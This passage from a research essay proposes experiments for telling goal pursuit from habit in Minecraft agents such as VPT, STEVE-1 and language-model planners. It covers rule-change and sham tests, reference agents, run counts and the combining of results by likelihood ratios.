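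### Changing the instruction

STEVE-1 needs no retraining, because the experimenter can give it a new instruction. Suppose the instruction changes from collecting wood to collecting dirt while it is chopping a tree. If it keeps chopping, its old tendencies are stronger than the instruction. Switching to digging wouldn't show that it is pursuing a goal, because the new words may simply have triggered digging.

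STEVE-1 can also follow an instruction indiscriminately. When Jucys and colleagues told it to "chop trees" near a village house, it ran to the house and spent several minutes destroying it. VPT's developers had earlier trained a version that took written instructions. The instructions affected how much wood, dirt and seeds it collected, but had no significant effect on what it crafted. When told to make a wooden pickaxe, it often made a stone one if it had the materials.

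A better test keeps the instruction the same and changes whether STEVE-1 needs the log. The experimenter puts STEVE-1 in front of a tree and asks for planks. In half the games it already has a log. If it is pursuing planks, it should chop when it has no log and craft when it has one. The instruction can't explain that difference, though a habit triggered by the log in its inventory still might. The task is also short enough for STEVE-1.

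A language-model planner allows a more informative test. The experimenter tells it at the start that each diamond and each flower scores a point. Once the planner has a stone pickaxe, the experimenter sends a message that diamonds no longer count. A planner that is pursuing points should stop looking for iron, because it needs an iron pickaxe to mine diamonds but not to pick flowers. A planner that is reproducing the usual order of steps should still go on to make the iron pickaxe. The message doesn't mention iron or pickaxes, so the planner has to work out that it no longer needs them.

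The planner could have a good reason to continue, just as the people in the snack studies may have planned to eat later. It might expect diamonds to count again, or make an iron pickaxe as a precaution. The experimenter should therefore state in the message that the game ends in ten minutes and that the scoring won't change again. The experimenter should also hide the score during the test, because a planner can learn from what it reads even with frozen weights. Some runs could require the planner to choose its next subgoal without writing out any reasoning, to copy the time pressure used with people. If the planner goes back to choosing the iron pickaxe only in those runs, it probably has a habit that its reasoning normally overrides.

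### A proposed devaluation experiment for machines

In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) propose, but have not run, a machine version of the devaluation experiment to help explain compulsive behaviour in people. Patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder more often keep responding for outcomes that have become worthless, and psychologists disagree about whether this reflects weak goal-directed control or unusually strong habits. An agent that shows the same behaviour could help researchers decide which explanation to test first in patients.

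In the proposed experiment, a language-model agent earns rewards for responding to cues. One copy trains briefly and an identical copy trains at length. The experimenter then makes an outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent. The test gives no feedback. If the agent keeps responding for the worthless outcome, three further results bear on the reason:

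| Explanation | Effect of longer training | Knowledge of which response earns what | Effect of silencing the link from cue to response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak goal-directed control | Little or none | Impaired | The agent keeps responding |
| Excess habit | The problem appears only after long training | Intact | The agent stops responding for the worthless outcome |

Schulz and Scheuber put most weight on silencing, which means switching off part of the network while it runs. A language model might produce the expected pattern of behaviour because its training text describes habits. To check for this, they would give an untrained copy of the agent a written account of the training and see whether it behaves the same way. Silencing avoids the problem because the agent receives the same text before and after part of the network is switched off.

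The knowledge test would be useful with Minecraft planners, since it separates an agent that ignores an outcome from one that doesn't know what its actions produce. The experimenter could ask a planner what an iron pickaxe is for, but this wouldn't work with VPT, which can't answer questions.

No one has isolated a link from cue to response in VPT that an experimenter could switch off, either. When Jucys and colleagues switched off individual outputs of its attention heads, the parts of the network that draw on earlier frames, this made no difference at moments when VPT was nearly certain to attack. They had more effect when they recorded the network's activity in front of a tree and in an empty field, and subtracted three times the difference while VPT played. It then failed to punch a tree directly in front of it. But this change seems to have suppressed the response to trees altogether,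 and the experiment that Schulz and Scheuber describe needs an agent that stops chopping when logs are worthless but still chops when it needs them.

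## Running the six tests together

Each of the six tests leaves some alternative explanation open, but not the same one in every case. The table compares the main version of each test.

| Edit | Diagnostic measure | Accounts it can separate | Memory the agent needs | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron ore moves to the surface | Digging down with iron in view | Habit of digging; pursuit of iron, even with an outdated belief | Very little if the iron is in view, minutes if it is not | A reflex to strike any ore |
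| Stone pickaxe takes dirt | Making a wooden pickaxe first | Working out the steps; habit or stored long-run predictions | Little, if the agent already knows the new recipe | Training rewarded the wooden pickaxe |
| Pickaxes break after ten blocks | Spares, or wood for them, before descending | Preparing for the job; crafting when the hand is empty | From one descent to the next, if untold | A habit of carrying spares |
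| Monsters appear by day | Sheltering when the sky and the danger don't match | Avoiding a known danger; hiding from a dark sky | Of earlier attacks, if untold | Poor vision in the dark |
| A plank hut replaces the trees | Taking planks after breaking out of the hut | Pursuit of wood; habit of chopping trees | A few seconds | A reflex triggered by planks |
| The agent starts with 64 logs | Choosing a tree over diamond ore | Chopping to get logs; chopping at the sight of a tree | Very little | Logs in the inventory trigger the next step |

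For VPT, the free logs are the best test to start with. They change no rule, so an outdated belief can't explain the result, and the choice comes in the first seconds of the game. The hut is a good second test because it also comes early, and breaking out shows the agent that walls supply wood. For a language-model planner, the dirt recipe should come first, because the experimenter can state the change and leave the planner to work out that it can skip the wooden pickaxe.

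The tool-life and night tests can come later, because VPT forgets a broken pickaxe within seconds and its reinforcement learning probably included no nights. The tests that need little memory still need some. When Jucys and colleagues wiped VPT's memory at every step, it struggled to chop a single log and never crafted anything.

### Agents whose workings are known

Before testing a trained agent, the experimenter should run the tests on simple agents built either to act from habit or to pursue a goal. The tests can classify VPT only if they distinguish these two kinds of agent. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023), which presents a virtual laboratory for tests borrowed from animal research, supplies random agents, agents with hand-written rules and learning agents for such comparisons. The Minecraft tests need at least three reference agents, one that follows a script, one that gives fixed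 responses to cues and one that plans.

The script replays a fixed sequence whatever happens. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) describes a similar program for Atari games, called the Brute, which searches for a good series of actions and repeats it. In the game Asterix, the Brute averaged 6,909 points and DQN, a standard learning agent, 3,501. When the game was changed to repeat the previous action 25% of the time instead of carrying out the new one, the Brute's score fell to 308 and DQN's only to 3,123. A list of exact key presses would be just as fragile in Minecraft, so the script should replay commands such as "gather four logs" and leave the movements to a controller.

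A working model of the stock of cue-triggered responses already exists. *Zero-shot Imitation Policy via Search in Demonstration Dataset* (Malato, Leopold and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent called ZIP that finds the recorded moment most similar to its present situation and copies what the human player did next. It searches again when the two situations diverge or after 128 steps. With 100 recordings of people looking for caves, ZIP found a cave in 43% of three-minute games, compared with 24% to 33% for three versions of VPT with extra training on the task. ZIP came second in a 2022 competition with four Minecraft tasks, behind a partly scripted entry.

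ZIP copies people who were trying to find a cave but does not have that goal itself, so success at such a task is weak evidence of goal pursuit. ZIP uses VPT's visual network to compare situations. If VPT and a version of ZIP with recordings of ordinary opening play behave differently in a test, the difference is therefore unlikely to come from how they process images.

The planner has a table of rules, such as what each block yields and what each recipe takes, and searches it for the shortest route to a given item. The experimenter can edit this rule table to turn an agent with an outdated belief into one that knows the new rule. The table below shows what the reference agents should do in the three tests to run first. In the first test, each agent also has an iron pickaxe and a choice between a tree and diamond ore.

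| Reference agent | Has 64 logs | Has broken out of the hut | Has sticks, planks and a table under the dirt recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Chops the tree | Looks for a tree | Makes a wooden pickaxe |
| Cue-triggered responses | Depends on the recordings | Probably looks for a tree | Makes a wooden pickaxe |
| Planner with the old table | Mines the ore | Looks for a tree | Makes a wooden pickaxe |
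| Planner with a corrected table | Mines the ore | Takes planks | Digs dirt |

A planner that never updates its table looks habitual in two of the three tests. Only the free-logs test shows that it is pursuing a goal, which is another reason to run that test first.

The people who analyse the results shouldn't know which agent produced them. For this reason, Burden, Voudouris and colleagues split into two teams in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023). One team simulated the results of 30 imaginary agents on tests of object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight. The other team tried to infer each agent's abilities from those results. It described about 75% of the agents correctly but missed the "fraudsters", which mimicked the ability with tricks such as going to wherever they last saw the reward. A Minecraft fraudster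 could be a cue-triggered agent with one extra response, ignoring trees when the inventory holds several logs. It would pass the free-logs test without pursuing any goal. The experimenter should include such an agent and check that the follow-up trial with a free crafting table exposes it.

### Edits that should make no difference

A trained agent may also do badly after a rule change because anything unfamiliar disrupts it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) altered Atari games in ways that should not make them harder, such as changing colours or stopping the traffic on a road the player has to cross. People who had practised the ordinary games did better on 13 of 15 altered ones. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard learning agents, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15.

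Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents had learned shortcuts instead of the skills the games seem to require. So if an agent does worse in a rule-change test, the new rule may have little to do with it. Planners may have a milder form of this problem. In *OpenApps* (2025), which tests agents on simulated computer applications, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 75% of tasks with the default appearance and 69% with a dark theme, though some of that gap could be due to chance.

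Each test therefore needs a sham edit, a change of the same kind that has no bearing on the choice. In the free-logs test, the agent could start with 64 feathers. In the dirt-recipe test, the experimenter could leave the stone pickaxe's recipe unchanged and tell the planner that paintings now take dirt instead of wool. The effect of the new rule is the difference between the real edit and the sham. Suppose an agent makes a wooden pickaxe in 90% of ordinary games, 75% of games with the sham and 70% with the dirt recipe. Only five points of the 20-point drop are due to the new recipe.

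Planners that keep notes between games also need a sham control for the notes. *MC-EvoBench* gave one planner notes from gathering and crafting birch wood, then tested it on acacia. With these notes, the planner completed 40% of the steps, the same as with no notes. With notes from attempting the birch tasks in reverse order, it completed 50%. The test used only five runs per condition, so the difference is probably noise, but an experimenter who compared only the reversed notes with no notes might have concluded that the planner had learned something useful.

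### The villager under the leaves

Sham edits don't reveal what an agent takes an object to be. VPT killed the villager under leaves in about 30% of games, and either a habit or a mistaken pursuit of wood could explain the attacks.

VPT's behavior after the attack is consistent with either goal pursuit or habit. In one recording it punched the villager for about three seconds, then looked up and chopped the logs above him. In another game it opened its inventory after the attack, as it normally does after chopping a tree, and the inventory was empty. It may have been checking for wood, or opening the inventory may just be the next step in a habitual sequence.

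Jucys and colleagues also found no clear boundary between the villager and the tree in how one layer of VPT's visual network represented the scene. But some part of the network may have distinguished the two. VPT often gives a probability above 99.99% to attacking a tree directly in front of it. In a preliminary trial, the researchers blocked every attack with a probability below 99%. VPT then left the villager alone but still chopped a real tree and made a wooden pickaxe, before getting stuck trying to dig through grass.

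The experimenter can use these probabilities to check VPT's perception for the hut test without running many games. This involves showing VPT a real tree, a false tree and a plank wall, and comparing its probability of attacking each.

### How many runs a test needs

As the trials with two villagers showed, VPT can behave differently from identical starts, so the experimenter has to compare rates over many games.

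The number of runs depends on how far apart the two rates are. A common standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. For rates p₁ and p₂, the number of runs needed in each condition is about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The table applies this to three cases, using Jucys and colleagues' estimate of about 15 minutes of processor time per run.

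| Rates to tell apart | Runs per condition | Processor time per condition | Processor time for both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 60% | 80 | 20 hours | 40 hours |
| 20% and 10% | 200 | 50 hours | 100 hours |
| 2% and 1% | 2,300 | 575 hours | 1,150 hours |

The higher rate in each row is roughly how often VPT makes an iron pickaxe, finds a diamond and makes a diamond pickaxe. Detecting that a rule change had halved the rate of diamond pickaxes would take one processor about seven weeks. DreamerV3 finds a diamond in only 0.4% of games, so detecting a fall to 0.2% would take about 11,700 games per condition.

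Experimenters should therefore measure things that agents do early and often, such as chopping the first tree, rather than diamond mining. Recording early behaviour also takes less processor time, because the run can stop once the agent has made its choice. If a ten-minute game takes 15 minutes of processor time, a one-minute run should take about a minute and a half. Eighty such runs take two hours, so a whole test takes eight hours, with eighty runs each for the ordinary game, the real edit, the sham and the competence check.

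Those figures are for one trained copy of an agent, and the cost rises with each separately trained copy that the experimenter adds.

### When the ordinary game is already too hard

Many available agents fail so early in the ordinary game that they would never reach the point where a rule change matters. *MC-EvoBench* measured how far agents get through 12 sequences of tasks, most of which begin with gathering a log. A sequence ends at the agent's first failure, and the score is the share of all steps in the sequence that the agent completed.

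| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Does nothing | 1.5% |
| JARVIS-1 with GPT-5.6 Sol choosing subgoals | 1.5% |
| VPT, trained only by imitation | 4.1% |
| JARVIS-1's controller alone | 7.5% |
| STEVE-1 | 8.4% |

The agent that did nothing scored above zero, apparently because two sequences begin with seeing coal, and there was already coal near the starting point. JARVIS-1's controller did better with the plain task instruction than with subgoals from a strong language model.

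The benchmark also recorded where agents failed in a larger set of sequences. STEVE-1 got a log in 24 of 42 attempts. It then made planks in 14 of the 21 runs that reached that step, sticks in 2 of 13, and a crafting table in neither of the 2 runs that got that far. An agent like this would never face the choice that the dirt recipe presents. If the experimenter counted only wooden pickaxes, the agent would seem to have understood the new recipe, because it would make none.

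The scores partly reflect the benchmark's strict limits, which allow at most 20 seconds to get a log, and partly its choice of agent. The benchmark used a version of VPT without reinforcement learning. Baker and colleagues report that this version makes only 0.19 crafting tables an hour, while their paid players made 5.44. The version with reinforcement learning usually gets as far as an iron pickaxe, so it is a much better subject. Some planners with scripted tools also perform above the floor, including one that Yi and colleagues limited to blocks it had seen or touched.

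A sensible rule would be to run a test only if the agent shows the old behaviour in at least half of ordinary games and passes the competence check at least half the time. If the agent misses either threshold, the experimenter can start it closer to the choice, for example at a crafting table with the materials in its inventory.

### Combining the results

The tests may well give conflicting results, and one way to combine them is with likelihood ratios. For each result, the experimenter divides its probability under the goal account by its probability under the habit account. A ratio above 1 favours the goal account, and a ratio below 1 favours habit.

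Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, applied this reasoning to an object moving through a small grid with four coloured balloons. In their "device" description, the object's next move depends on its last move and what is directly in front of it. In their "agent" description, the object usually takes a shortest path to a balloon. The odds favoured the device description by more than 100 million to 1 when the object ran in circles for 25 steps, and the agent description by about 940 to 1 when it went straight to a balloon.

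The method only compares the descriptions it is given. When the object moved at random for 100 steps, the calculation gave the device description a probability of 92%, even though both descriptions had predicted the moves slightly less well than assigning equal chances to all four directions would have. A Minecraft experiment should therefore include a random agent as a third candidate. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small grid worlds.

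In Minecraft, the experimenter can estimate the probabilities from the reference agents by building many cue-triggered agents from different recordings and many planners with different weaknesses, then counting how many of each produce a given result. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Result for the trained agent | Share of planners that do this | Share of cue-triggered agents that do this | Likelihood ratio |
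|---|---|---|---|
| With 64 logs, chooses the ore more often | 80% | 30% | 8/3 |
| Starting with a stone pickaxe, makes no wooden one | 80% | 30% | 8/3 |
| After breaking out of the hut, walks away | 30% | 60% | 1/2 |

If the two accounts start out equally likely and the results are independent under each account, the odds in favour of goal pursuit are:

8/3 × 8/3 × 1/2 ≈ 3.6

That is a probability of 78%. But the first two results share a confound, because a habit triggered by what is in the inventory could produce both. Suppose the same 30% of cue-triggered agents pass both tests. The probability that a cue-triggered agent passes both is then 30%, not 30% × 30% = 9%. For the planners it is still 80% × 80% = 64%, so the odds become:

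0.64 / 0.30 × 1/2 ≈ 1.1

The probability of goal pursuit falls to 52%, so the experimenter has learned almost nothing from the three tests. To avoid this mistake, the experimenter should put every reference agent through all the tests and count how many produce the whole set of results, instead of multiplying the ratios from the separate tests.
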